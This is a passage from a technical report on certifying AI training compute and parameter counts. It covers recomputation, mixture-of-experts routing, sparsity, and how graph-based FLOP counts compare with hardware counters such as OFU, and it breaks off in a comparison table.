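If a compiler decides beforehand what to discard, the schedule includes the repeated operations and a checker can count them. A compiler can also plan to move tensors out of fast memory and bring them back. *MATCHA* (2026) describes a planner for small devices with several processors. The planner can keep each intermediate tensor in on-chip memory or move it to larger off-chip memory until a later operation needs it.

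Other systems decide during the run. Shi and colleagues describe AntMan, which moves tensors to the host computer's memory when a GPU runs short of its own. This adds data transfers but no arithmetic, and because the tensors still occupy host memory, a bound on GPU memory does not bound the total. A runtime policy could also discard tensors and recompute them when needed. It could guarantee a memory limit by discarding tensors before any allocation that would exceed the limit, and stopping the run if it could not discard enough. But the amount of arithmetic would then depend on which tensors it discarded.

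That amount can be large. Suppose the example transformer keeps only the input to its first layer and has room for the activations of one layer. To run the backward pass for layer 32, it runs all 32 layers forward again. For layer 31 it runs 31 layers, and so on. This makes 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 layer runs, equivalent to 16.5 extra forward passes. The arithmetic rises to 6 + 2 × 16.5 = 39 FLOPs per parameter per token, but this saves only about 1 GB of activation memory compared with keeping one checkpoint per layer.

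| Plan for the 32 layers | Activations for one sequence | FLOPs per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 17.2 GB | 6 |
| Keep the input to every eighth layer | 4.4 GB | 8 |
| Keep the input to every layer | 1.6 GB | 8 |
| Keep only the first layer's input | 0.6 GB | 39 |

A certificate must take both of its bounds from the same row. If a developer stated 1.6 GB and 6 FLOPs, each number would be correct for some of these plans, but none of them achieves both. If a policy evicts tensors during the run, the developer needs either a proven limit on how often the policy can recompute each tensor, or a meter that counts the repeated work and stops the program at its arithmetic budget.

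### Recomputation and the legal count

The European Commission says providers need not count "recomputation of activations to save memory" toward a model's cumulative training compute, though its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. With full recomputation, chips do 8 FLOPs for every 6 that count. A training run in which the chips did 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs could therefore count as 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold for systemic risk.

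The adjustment depends on how the provider made its estimate. The 6PD shortcut already leaves out recomputation, so a provider using it has nothing to subtract. A hardware-based estimate includes recomputation if its utilisation figure comes from hardware counters, but not if that figure is MFU. A provider who failed to subtract included recomputation would overstate its compute by a quarter of the reported figure, which would use up most of the 30 per cent margin.

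A certificate can avoid this confusion by giving two totals, one for all the arithmetic in the schedule and one that excludes recomputation. The checker should verify which operations are recomputation, since a developer could lower the legal count by mislabeling useful work. It can require each excluded operation to repeat an earlier one with the same operator and inputs. Operations that use random numbers must also reuse the same numbers.

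The guidelines are less clear about whether recomputation counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOPs, which identifies general-purpose models. For models without systemic risk, they count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and they mention recomputation only when excluding it from the cumulative total. But that total is supposed to include all compute that contributes directly, so the exclusion implies that recomputation is not a direct contribution. If the example transformer trained on 2 trillion tokens with full recomputation, the chips would do 1.22 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is above the threshold, but the count without recomputation would be 9.2 × 10^22, which is below it.

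## Parameter counts, sparsity and mixture-of-experts models

The example transformer uses all its parameters on every token, so its parameter count, 6.57 billion, determines both how much memory its weights need and most of its arithmetic. Many large models now use only some of their parameters on each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many separate small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them to process a token. The memory for its weights depends on the larger number, while most of the arithmetic depends on the smaller one. Both numbers can be calculated from a graph, but only if someone can tell which of its arrays are parameters.

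### Which arrays are parameters

A compiled training step takes in arrays and returns new ones. For the example transformer, the inputs are the weights, Adam's two running averages for each weight, and a batch of text. At this level they are all just arrays of numbers, and the running averages have the same shapes as the weights. Counting the values in every array that carries over to the next step would give 19.7 billion, three times the parameter count.

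PyTorch's exported graphs label the parameters, but a developer trying to get under a size limit could label a weight as input data. A checker can test the labels by asking three questions about each array:

- Does it persist from one step to the next?
- Does the forward pass use it?
- Does the training step change it?

Weights being trained pass all three tests. A batch of text fails the first, and Adam's running averages fail the second because only the optimiser uses them. Frozen weights, which the model uses but the run doesn't change, fail only the third, as do constants such as a table of positional encodings computed from a formula. Frozen weights and constants can't be told apart from the graph of one run, because they differ in how their values were produced before the run. Counting both as parameters gives an upper bound on the number of learned values.

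A model can have several optimisers and some values that none of them updates, so the simpler rule of counting whatever the optimiser updates is unreliable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model, describes three update methods for different groups of weights. Two of them keep one running average per weight instead of Adam's two, so an inspector can't work out the parameter count by dividing the optimiser's memory by a fixed number. After each step, the program also adjusts a set of biases that steer tokens away from overloaded experts, using the number of tokens each expert received rather than gradients. The biases pass all three tests, so an exact count has to include them, although there are too few to matter in a total of hundreds of billions.

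Petrie and Aarne suggest that a software framework could require developers to declare the architecture in advance, which would make model size "trivial to verify". This works if the framework itself creates every weight from the declaration. If the program can also load arrays as data, developers could load learned values that way without declaring them.

### Shared, frozen and packed weights

If the example transformer had separate vocabulary tables for input and output instead of a shared one, it would have 131 million more parameters but do the same arithmetic. A checker can recognise a shared table only if both operations refer to the same array, so if an export tool wrote out two copies, the checker would count 131 million parameters too many. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with two separate tables. Adding 32,000 tokens to its vocabulary gave each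 table 32,000 new rows of 2,688 numbers, or 172,032,000 new parameters in total.

Developers often adapt a model by freezing its weights and training small additions called adapters. Suppose each of the 128 attention matrices in the example transformer gets an adapter made of two thin matrices, of shapes 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096. The adapters have 16.8 million parameters, about 0.26 per cent of the model. Training them still takes a lot of arithmetic, because both the forward and backward passes go through the frozen weights. The program skips only the gradients for the frozen weights, so a frozen parameter takes four FLOPs per token instead of six. The total is about 26.4 billion FLOPs per token before attention scores. Applying the factor of six to the trained parameters alone would give 0.1 billion, which is too low by a factor of about 260.

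The set of frozen weights can also change during a run. DeepSeek kept most of V4.1-Flash's image encoder frozen until a late stage of pre-training, then trained it with the rest of the model. DeepSeek later froze the main network while training a module that speeds up text generation. A certificate for such a run needs a separate count for each stage.

Packing can make a model look smaller than it is. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that V4-Flash stores its experts' weights in a 4-bit format. Software usually packs two such weights into each 8-bit byte, so the graph may show an array with half as many elements as there are weights. Of V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters, about 277 billion are in the routed experts, based on the dimensions DeepSeek published. A checker that counted each packed byte as one parameter would get a total of roughly 146 billion. The checker should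 also exclude the scaling factors that packed formats store for each small block of weights.

### The arithmetic of an expert layer

In a typical expert layer, a small matrix called the router gives each token a score for every expert. The token goes to the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

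Let T be the number of tokens, E the number of experts, and c the FLOPs one expert needs for one token. Let n₁, n₂, …, n_E be the numbers of tokens that the experts receive. These numbers depend on the data. But each token goes to exactly k experts, so they always add up to T × k, and if the experts are all the same size, their total arithmetic is

c × (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_E) = T × k × c

whatever the router decides.

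Suppose we replace the feed-forward part of each layer in the example transformer with eight experts, each as large as the original, and send each token to two of them. Each expert performs 268 million FLOPs per token in the forward pass. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the experts in a layer perform 4,096 × 2 × 268,435,456 FLOPs, or 2.20 trillion.

| Tokens received by the eight experts | Busiest expert (trillion FLOPs) | All experts (trillion FLOPs) |
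|---|---|---|
| 1,024 each | 0.27 | 2.20 |
| 3,000, 2,000, 1,200, 800, 500, 400, 200 and 92 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| 4,096 for two experts, none for the others | 1.10 | 2.20 |

The bound for the whole layer is exact, but if each expert has its own device, a sound bound for one device is 1.10 trillion FLOPs, four times that device's share under even routing.

The router adds only 65,536 FLOPs per token here, compared with 537 million for the two chosen experts. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) counts the router's parameters separately because the router scores every expert for every token, so its compute grows with the total number of experts, E, instead of the number chosen per token, k.

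A checker has to bound the expert layer as a unit to get this result. Any one expert might receive all 4,096 tokens, so bounding the eight experts separately and adding the bounds would give 8.80 trillion FLOPs. For V4-Pro, which sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, the same mistake would make the bound 64 times too high.

The formula also requires experts of equal size. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies models with experts trimmed to different widths, so it has to record how often tokens go to each expert to estimate the arithmetic. A sound bound for such a model assumes that every token goes to the k largest experts. For comparison, the paper includes a method that removes a quarter of the experts, which reduces storage but not the arithmetic per token, because each token still goes to the same number of full-sized experts.

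### Whether a static graph can describe the routing

Petrie and Aarne state that expert routing "cannot be described with a standard static computation graph upfront", which is one reason they prefer to log operations as they happen. The only source they cite for this is DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for moving tokens between chips that hold different experts. By default, when using DeepEP, the host processor waits for the GPU to send the number of incoming tokens, and a fixed graph cannot include such a wait.

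NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes two ways around the problem. The Megatron-Core training library uses CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the host can replay with a single command. Every array must have the same shape in each replay, which is a stricter requirement than being able to write down a computation graph.

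One solution is to give each expert a fixed number of slots. If the router assigns an expert more tokens than it has slots, the surplus tokens skip that expert and pass unchanged to the next part of the model. The program fills any empty slots with padding. Suppose each of the eight experts has 1,280 slots, 25 per cent more than its even share. The layer then does 2.75 trillion FLOPs however the tokens are routed. Under the uneven routing in the table, two experts overflow and the layer drops 2,440 of the 8,192 assignments, while 4,488 slots hold padding, so only 1.54 trillion of the FLOPs process real tokens.

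The other solution avoids dropping tokens by reserving enough space for the worst case, which is 4,096 slots per expert in the example. The kernels read the actual token counts from GPU memory and skip the padding. The recorded graph is then the same for every routing. Applying the usual 2MNK formula to the padded arrays gives 8.80 trillion FLOPs, but the kernels do only 2.20 trillion, so the cost table needs a special entry for these kernels based on T × k.

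The second solution uses more memory because worst-case buffers can be larger than the data they usually hold, by a factor proportional to the number of devices that share the experts. Megatron-Core reduces the waste by temporarily copying popular experts to less busy devices. It can also share one worst-case buffer among all the layers and store only the activations of real tokens, in pages of 64 tokens. Paging lowers typical memory use but not the provable maximum, since tokens could be concentrated on the same device in every layer. A memory certificate would have to allow for that case or require the program to stop when it runs out of pages.

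In DeepSeek-V4's first three expert layers, a fixed hash function picks the experts based on the token's vocabulary ID, so anyone with the training text can calculate each expert's load in those layers before the run.

Petrie and Aarne's statement is therefore too strong when applied to a limit on arithmetic. A static graph usually can't show which expert will process a given token, how busy each device will be or which tokens the layer will drop, so a rule about any of those would need a log. But a static graph can describe a layer that accepts every possible routing, and with a fixed k, the total arithmetic doesn't depend on the routing.

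### Routing with a variable number of experts

Some routers can use fewer than k experts for a token. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares ways of turning scores into weights, and a token's second expert can get a weight of exactly zero. The paper still counts both experts as active, which is right for an upper bound, though a program that skipped the zero-weight expert would do less arithmetic.

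The bound is looser if the router keeps adding experts for a token until their scores reach a given total. In the example, any token could then use all eight experts, so the bound rises from 2.20 to 8.80 trillion FLOPs. Limiting the whole sequence to 8,192 assignments would bring it back to 2.20 trillion, while still letting some tokens use more experts than others. Alternatively, each expert can pick a fixed number of tokens. If each picks 1,024, the total is exactly 2.20 trillion, although one token might get eight experts and another none.

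### Counting a model spread over several devices

With eight experts per layer, the example transformer has 36.6 billion parameters and uses 10.9 billion of them for each token. If eight devices each hold one expert from every layer, along with a full copy of everything else, the graph on any one device contains 6.57 billion parameters. That is about the same as the original dense model, because the graph omits the other seven experts in each layer. Adding up all eight graphs gives 52.6 billion, which is more than the model's 36.6 billion because the sum counts the attention matrices, routers and vocabulary table eight times.

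Megatron-Core's format for saved models stores each piece of a weight array with the shape of the complete array and the position of the piece within it. A checker can use this to count each complete array once and confirm that the pieces cover it. It should also treat the temporary copies of popular experts as duplicates.

Recorded CUDA graphs are a poor basis for a parameter count. When a device works on several small batches at once, Megatron-Core may record separate forward and backward graphs for each layer and each batch. Four layers and eight batches produce 64 graphs, and each layer's weights appear in 16 of them. In one common mode, the library records only the parts of a layer with fixed shapes and runs the experts outside the graphs. For the example model, those graphs would include the 2.1 billion parameters in the attention matrices and routers but omit the other 34.5 billion,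 which are in the experts and the vocabulary table.

### Total and active parameters in current models

DeepSeek published enough of V4-Pro's dimensions for readers to check its headline figures. Each expert has three 7,168 × 3,072 matrices, for a total of 66,060,288 parameters. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts (each token is sent to only some of these) and one shared expert.

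| Part of V4-Pro | Stored (billion) | Used for one token (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,547.4 | 24.2 |
| Shared experts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All experts | 1,551.4 | 28.2 |
| Whole model, as reported | 1,600 | 49 |

The experts account for almost all the stored parameters but only 58 per cent of the active ones. Most of the other active parameters are in the attention layers.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters in its main network and two active parameter counts. It uses 16 billion parameters for each token it generates but only 8 billion for each prompt token, because most prompt tokens can skip the upper half of the network. During training, the model predicts a token at every position, so the 16 billion figure should apply.

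The model also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of two to four tokens. There are 48 tables, each with about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. For each token, the model reads one row from each table, or 12,288 of the 196 billion values. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash has a third as many total parameters as V4-Pro, which is true of the main network. With the lookup tables included, it has almost half as many.

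Developers also disagree about which parameters count as active. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* gives a total of 31.75 billion parameters for its model. The active count is 3.31 billion without the input vocabulary table and 3.75 billion with it, 13 per cent more. The lower figure is the better basis for counting arithmetic, because the parameters in the input table take part in no multiplication. The choice matters more in small models. One of the models in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* has 108 million active parameters, of which 41 million are in the input table.

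Even a model's total parameter count can depend on what the count is for. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters, while Petrie and Aarne give 671 billion. The larger figure includes a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts an additional token during training and isn't needed to generate text.

### Zeros in weights and activations

Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to a sum, so a program that can locate the zeros can skip those multiplications. Weights may be zero because a developer pruned them, and activations may be zero because of the function that produced them. The Indian-language model, for example, uses a function that squares positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

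Ordinary kernels multiply zeros like any other values, so they do the full amount of arithmetic. The dense count is still a sound upper bound for a kernel that skips zeros, because that kernel does only some of the dense multiplications. But an analysis based only on shapes can't measure the saving, because an array's shape doesn't depend on its values. Suppose 90 per cent of the activations entering the second feed-forward matrix in each layer of the dense example transformer are zero. A kernel that skipped them all would reduce the forward pass from 15.3 billion to 11.4 billion FLOPs per token, but the static count would stay at 15.3 billion.

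Lower bounds are more fragile. The earlier argument that 6PD is a lower bound for this model assumed that the chip carries out every multiplication. If its kernels skip multiplications by zero, the shapes alone guarantee very little compute, because the activations might all be zero. Someone trying to prove that a run exceeded a limit would need the actual values. They could count the zeros in fixed weights before an inference run, but zeros in activations appear only during the run.

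### Why advertised sparse speeds are double

Scattered zeros are hard for a chip to exploit, so NVIDIA's recent GPUs support a regular pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The software stores the other two, each with a 2-bit label giving its place in the group. The chip uses the labels to pick out the two matching activations and does two multiplications instead of four. With 16-bit weights, a group takes 36 bits instead of 64.

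A chip that skips half the multiplications in a dense product can finish in half the time. Vendors express this as a doubled peak rate by counting the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to counting compute, gives the dense 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s. NVIDIA also advertises about 1,979 trillion with sparsity, although the chip still performs at most 989 trillion operations per second.

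Confusing the dense and sparse peak rates can double or halve an estimate based on chip time. Suppose a developer trains a dense model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of the dense peak. The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOPs, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Applying the same utilisation to the sparse peak gives 2.05 × 10^25. The same run reaches only 20 per cent of the sparse peak, and applying that figure to the dense peak gives 5.1 × 10^24. This second error is more useful to a developer who wants to avoid the rules, because it puts the run below the threshold. Both errors are far outside the permitted 30 per cent. Sparsity can also make minimum run times wrong. If SOLAR, the tool that Lin and colleagues use to derive them, paired a dense count with the dense peak for a program that skips zeros, a chip could beat the resulting minimum.

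### Skipped blocks in attention

Attention kernels skip work in whole blocks. Under causal attention, a sequence of 4,096 tokens has 8,390,656 pairs in which a token attends to itself or an earlier one, almost exactly half of all pairs. A kernel that works in blocks of 128 × 128 pairs divides the full table into 1,024 blocks and has to compute 528 of them, because the blocks on the diagonal contain both allowed and masked pairs. It therefore computes about 3 per cent more pairs than the causal rule allows. An upper bound that is lowered to reflect causal skipping must account for the block size. The graph must also encode the causal rule, since a mask supplied as ordinary data could allow any pair.

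Other models choose which tokens to attend to based on the input. In many layers, V4-Pro compresses every four tokens into one entry, and each token attends to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries and to a window of 128 recent tokens. Because the number of selected entries is fixed, the arithmetic for attending to them has a tight bound whichever entries the model picks, as it does with a fixed number of experts.

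Finding the best entries also takes arithmetic. For a token at the end of a million-token text, V4-Pro scores 250,000 entries in each of these layers. Based on the published dimensions, this scoring takes about 4.1 billion FLOPs, while attending to the selected entries takes 0.3 billion. A count that included only the selected entries would leave out more than 90 per cent of the work. V4.1-Flash limits the search in some of its later layers to a fixed pool of candidates, but the first layer that builds the pool still scans the whole text.

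Published FLOP figures for these models may also use a different unit. When comparing compute per generated token, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts an 8-bit operation as half a FLOP and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. V4-Pro does its scoring in a 4-bit format, so the 4.1 billion operations would count as about 1 billion FLOPs on that scale.

### Which parameter count a claim needs

| Claim | Count to use |
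|---|---|
| The model has at most X learned values | Stored parameters, each counted once |
| The weights fit in memory | Stored parameters at their actual precision, including copies on each device |
| The gradients and optimiser state fit in memory | Trained parameters, including experts that receive no tokens |
| Processing a token takes at most X FLOPs | Active parameters that take part in multiplications, plus attention scores and any search |
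| Training takes at most X FLOPs | Active parameters, at six FLOPs per token if trained and four if frozen, plus attention scores, any search and the optimiser |

The number of active parameters is not a good estimate of how much memory a model needs, because different tokens use different experts. If V4-Pro's router chose experts uniformly at random, a batch of 1,000 tokens would almost certainly use all 384 experts in a layer.

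The stored parameter count is just as misleading for estimating training compute. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the 6PD shortcut gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOPs, about 32 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Using only the 49 billion active parameters gives 9.7 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The lower figure leaves out attention scores, the search for entries and all later training, so it doesn't show that the model is under the threshold.

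The estimate also leaves out a safeguard that DeepSeek used when training became unstable. For a while after each problem, the program computed the routing with slightly older weights, which took an extra forward pass for each batch. Doing this in every step would have raised the estimate by a third, to 1.3 × 10^25. DeepSeek used the safeguard only occasionally, so the real increase was much smaller. But a bound proven before the run would have had to include the extra pass in every step, unless the program limited how often it could happen.

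## Whether counts from the graph agree with hardware counters

The counts in the earlier sections assume that a chip does the arithmetic in its graph. Hardware counters, which record events on the chip as they happen, can test this assumption. For large matrix multiplications on NVIDIA chips, the graph and hardware counts usually agree to within a few per cent, and the chip tends to do slightly more arithmetic than the graph specifies. The gap can exceed 50 per cent for small matrices, and a tool that counts operations from the graph can miss all the arithmetic in a custom kernel.

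### What the counters record

One way to measure arithmetic is to count instructions by type, as NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute does for each kernel. Even these measured counts must be converted to FLOPs with a table, which counts each addition or multiplication as one FLOP, each fused multiply-add as two, and each matrix instruction as a fixed number that depends on the chip. On NVIDIA's V100, one matrix instruction multiplies two 16 × 16 blocks, which takes 8,192 FLOPs. The standard matrix instruction on the later A100 performs half as many.

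Profiling a whole training run this way would be impractical. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, a GPU can collect only a limited number of counters at once, so the profiler may have to run a kernel several times, restoring its memory before each repeat. The profiler can also rerun the entire program, but this works only if the program launches the same kernels every time.

Continuous monitoring uses a simpler measure, the share of cycles in which the chip's matrix units (Tensor Cores) were busy. NVIDIA's *Profiling* calls this tensor activity. It is an average over an interval and doesn't show which kernel used the matrix units. A reading of 20 per cent could mean that a fifth of the chip's processors were fully busy throughout the interval, or that all of them were for a fifth of it. OpenXLA's *Overview Page* describes a similar figure for Google's TPUs, also from hardware counters.

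Some tools display a FLOP rate without measuring any FLOPs. According to OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool*, the profiler XProf divides the compiler's static count by the measured time. Such a rate can't confirm the static count, because any error in the count carries over to the rate. Measurement has also been unreliable in the past. In a 2022 discussion of Epoch AI's compute estimates, a researcher there called profilers "surprisingly buggy".

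### Turning busy cycles into a share of peak

The model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) that developers report depends on a formula for the model's arithmetic. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, propose a counterpart that needs no such formula. They work at NVIDIA and call it overall FLOP utilisation (OFU):

OFU = tensor activity × (clock frequency ÷ maximum clock frequency)

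The peak rate assumes that the chip's clock runs at full speed, but real chips slow their clocks to limit power and heat. In NVIDIA's example, an A100 performs about 253 trillion FLOP/s, or 81 per cent of its peak, while its tensor activity is 93 per cent. A clock running at about 87 per cent of its maximum would explain the difference.

Suppose an H100, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, trains the example transformer at 8,000 tokens per second. At 45.9 billion FLOPs per token, its MFU is 37.1 per cent. If the counters show tensor activity of 45 per cent and an average clock of 1,550 MHz out of 1,830, the OFU is 38.1 per cent. The chip would then have done about 2.7 per cent more matrix arithmetic than the count from the graph.

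OFU must be calculated with the maximum clock of the matrix units, which can be lower than the chip's general maximum. An H100's general clock can reach 1,980 MHz, but its matrix units stop at 1,830 MHz for most formats. Dividing by 1,980 would give an OFU of 35.2 per cent, which would wrongly imply that the chip had done less arithmetic than the model requires. Each clock reading is a momentary sample rather than an average, but this causes little error over long periods. When Pedersen and colleagues took readings every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the resulting error stayed below about 0.22 percentage points.

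A more important limitation for a cap on arithmetic is that tensor activity doesn't reveal the number format. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per busy cycle as 16-bit ones, so an hour at an OFU of 40 per cent could mean 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs at 16 bits or 2.8 × 10^18 at 8 bits. Without a record of the formats, a sound upper bound has to assume the fastest format the chip supports.

OFU also leaves out arithmetic on the chip's ordinary cores. This hardly matters in a normal transformer, since matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 per cent of the FLOPs in a layer, according to a study that Pedersen and colleagues cite. But an H100's ordinary cores can perform about 67 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, and a developer could use them to hide arithmetic from this counter. A meter would need to measure arithmetic on those cores too, or add their full capacity to the total.

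### Padding inside a matrix multiplication

The chip often does more than 2MNK FLOPs because its kernels work on blocks of a fixed size. A kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles. If the matrix doesn't divide evenly, the kernel fills the last tiles with zeros and computes them in full. Many recent kernels also group tiles into clusters and round the number of tiles up to a whole number of clusters. For an output with M rows, tiles of T rows and clusters C tiles high, the padded number of rows is

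M′ = ⌈⌈M ÷ T⌉ ÷ C⌉ × C × T

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The same rule gives the padded number of columns, N′. The shared dimension K only needs rounding up to a whole number of tiles, which gives K′. The chip then does 2 × M′ × N′ × K′ FLOPs.

The names of one family of NVIDIA kernels include the tile and cluster sizes. Pedersen and colleagues give one name ending in "256x160_64x4_2x1", which appears to mean output tiles of 256 × 160, steps of 64 along the shared dimension, and clusters of two tiles by one. Suppose this kernel multiplies the tokens of one sequence by the example transformer's first feed-forward matrix, which has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. The columns would fill 102.4 tiles, so the kernel rounds up to 103 tiles, or 16,480 columns.

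| Tokens | Rows after padding | Count from the graph (billion FLOPs) | Work on the chip (billion FLOPs) | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 549.8 | 553.0 | 0.6% |
| 4,100 | 4,608 | 550.3 | 622.1 | 13% |
| 100 | 512 | 13.4 | 69.1 | 415% |

Four more tokens add 13 per cent to the work because they need a 17th row of tiles, and the clusters round the number of rows up to 18. For 100 tokens, the library would normally use a kernel with smaller tiles, so the last row of the table shows how much work a poor choice of kernel would add.

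If the chip used this kernel for every matrix in the layers, padding would add about 1.2 per cent to their arithmetic in the forward and backward passes, or 0.5 billion FLOPs per token. The earlier bound of 46.5 billion FLOPs per token left only 0.6 billion for everything except matrix multiplication. That bound holds for the graph, but a bound on the chip's arithmetic needs a separate allowance for padding.

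Pedersen and colleagues measured the extra work on H100 and GB200 chips. They used square matrices from 128 to 16,384 on a side, in steps of 128, and about 1,000 others with random sizes.

| Size of square matrix | Average extra work | Largest extra work |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 or more, a multiple of 128 | 2–3% | about 9% |
| 4,096 or more, random size | about 5% | about 12% |
| Under 512 | not stated | over 50% |

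The padding formula predicted the profiled count to within 1,000 FLOPs in every test of kernels whose names contain their tile sizes. For other kernels, some of the formula's inputs are missing, so an exact prediction requires inspecting the program as it runs. NVIDIA's library chooses the kernel based on the matrix shape, number format, chip and other factors. The graph includes the shape and format, but not the chip or the library's selection rules.

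A sound bound can still cover an unknown kernel if the library guarantees a maximum tile and cluster size. Padding can never add a full cluster to a dimension, or a full tile to the shared one. Suppose clusters cover at most 512 × 512 entries and tiles cover at most 128 steps of the shared dimension. With 4,096 tokens, the feed-forward multiplication then takes at most

2 × (4,096 + 512) × (16,384 + 512) × (4,096 + 128) = 658 billion FLOPs

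This is 20 per cent above the count from the graph, compared with 0.6 per cent if the certificate names the kernel.

### Controlled tests on 3,500 multiplications

Pedersen and colleagues tested whether padding explains the gap between the counters and the 2MNK formula. For each of seven combinations of chip and number format, they ran 500 multiplications with random dimensions, each for five minutes. They calculated the true MFU from 2MNK and the running time, then compared it with OFU before and after correcting for the extra FLOPs the profiler counted.

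| Chip and format | Average error of OFU (percentage points) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 |

TF32 is a reduced-precision format that NVIDIA chips use for 32-bit numbers. On the H100, the correction removes nearly all the error, which is strong evidence that the chip performs 2MNK FLOPs plus padding. On the GB200, it leaves OFU about one point too low. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that rapid sampling of the counters causes this. They summarise the corrected error as at most two points, but 5 per cent of the 4-bit tests on the GB200 had larger errors.

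### Production jobs and two wrong formulas

Agreement was much weaker for training jobs. Pedersen and colleagues compared MFU with OFU on 608 jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs and reported MFU through Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library, which calculates FLOPs from a formula for the model's architecture.

The average MFU was 25.1 per cent and the average OFU was 25.0 per cent, but the averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. The two measures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and by more than 10 points in about a fifth of the jobs. Their correlation was only 0.53, where 1 would mean that OFU rose with MFU in an exact straight line. The paper's abstract gives 0.78 for the 608 jobs, but according to the detailed results, that figure excludes 82 jobs with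 known errors in Megatron-LM's formula.

One of these errors affected a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs. The model shrank each token's row from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the formula used 2,048 as the size of the experts' input, so it overstated the model's arithmetic by a factor of about three. The job's reported MFU was 54.27 per cent, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but its OFU was 25.58 per cent.

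The other error affected an 8-billion-parameter model that combined attention layers, Mamba layers (an alternative to attention that carries a summary of earlier tokens forward), and both dense and mixture-of-experts feed-forward layers. The formula counted every layer as attention plus a dense feed-forward part. This gave an MFU of 24.51 per cent, while the OFU was 15.56 per cent. With the corrected formula, later runs of a similar model had an MFU of about 18 per cent and an OFU of 18.5 to 18.7 per cent.

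The correction worked less well for the 288-GPU job. It lowered the MFU to 18.45 per cent, so the chips still appeared to do 39 per cent more arithmetic than the formula predicted. Pedersen and colleagues don't explain the remaining gap or say whether the job used recomputation. Full recomputation would add a third to the arithmetic, and 4 per cent padding would account for the rest.

Many other differences remain unexplained. Of the 526 jobs left after the exclusions, about 88 still differed by more than 10 points. The 48 jobs on 16 GPUs differed by 12.2 points on average, with little variation between them, which suggests a systematic cause. Jobs on 768 or more GPUs agreed to within 5 points on average.

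Agreement was much better in a later training run on 6,144 GB200s, which Pedersen and colleagues followed for 711 hours. The correlation between job averages was 0.977 across 174 jobs, and the two measures differed by less than one point on average. The model used 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers, so the researchers had to combine the peak rates based on how many FLOPs used each format. For example, if half the FLOPs run at a peak of 2,500 trillion per second and half at 5,000 trillion, the combined peak is 3,333 trillion. The split has to come from the program, because the counter doesn't record it.

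### Whether the graph would have avoided the errors

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large discrepancies "consistently traced back" to wrong FLOP formulas in the training software. They base this conclusion on the cases they investigated, which included the largest discrepancies but not the 88 or so unexplained ones. They argue that hand-written formulas are brittle because someone has to update them for each new architecture, while hardware counters require no assumptions about the model.

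This criticism is much weaker against a count taken from the actual graph. Megatron-LM's formula described the model its programmers expected. The graph would have shown the experts' matrices with an input dimension of 512, so the 2MNK rule would have given the right count without anyone knowing why the dimension was smaller. The graph would also have shown which layers used attention.

A graph count still relies on hand-written formulas, but for operators instead of whole architectures. There are fewer operators, their formulas change less often, and anyone can test each formula separately, as was done for the most important one with the 3,500 multiplications. Missing formulas are the greater danger. For example, Mamba layers often use custom kernels, which a counter might count as zero, so a graph-based tool could have replaced an overestimate with an underestimate.

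Pedersen and colleagues did not derive a count from the graph for any of their jobs, so their study doesn't test this alternative. It shows that engineers at a leading chip company could overstate a model's arithmetic by a factor of three and not notice until they looked at the counters.

### Profiled counts for complete models

Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Pagoda*. They counted FLOPs from the ONNX graphs of five models and compared the totals with instruction counts from Nsight Compute. They were studying small devices for use outside data centres, but these lacked some of the necessary counters, so they profiled the models on a desktop GPU.

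| Model | Count from the graph (billion FLOPs) | Profiled count (billion FLOPs) | Profiled count relative to graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 526.6 | 579.9 | +10% |
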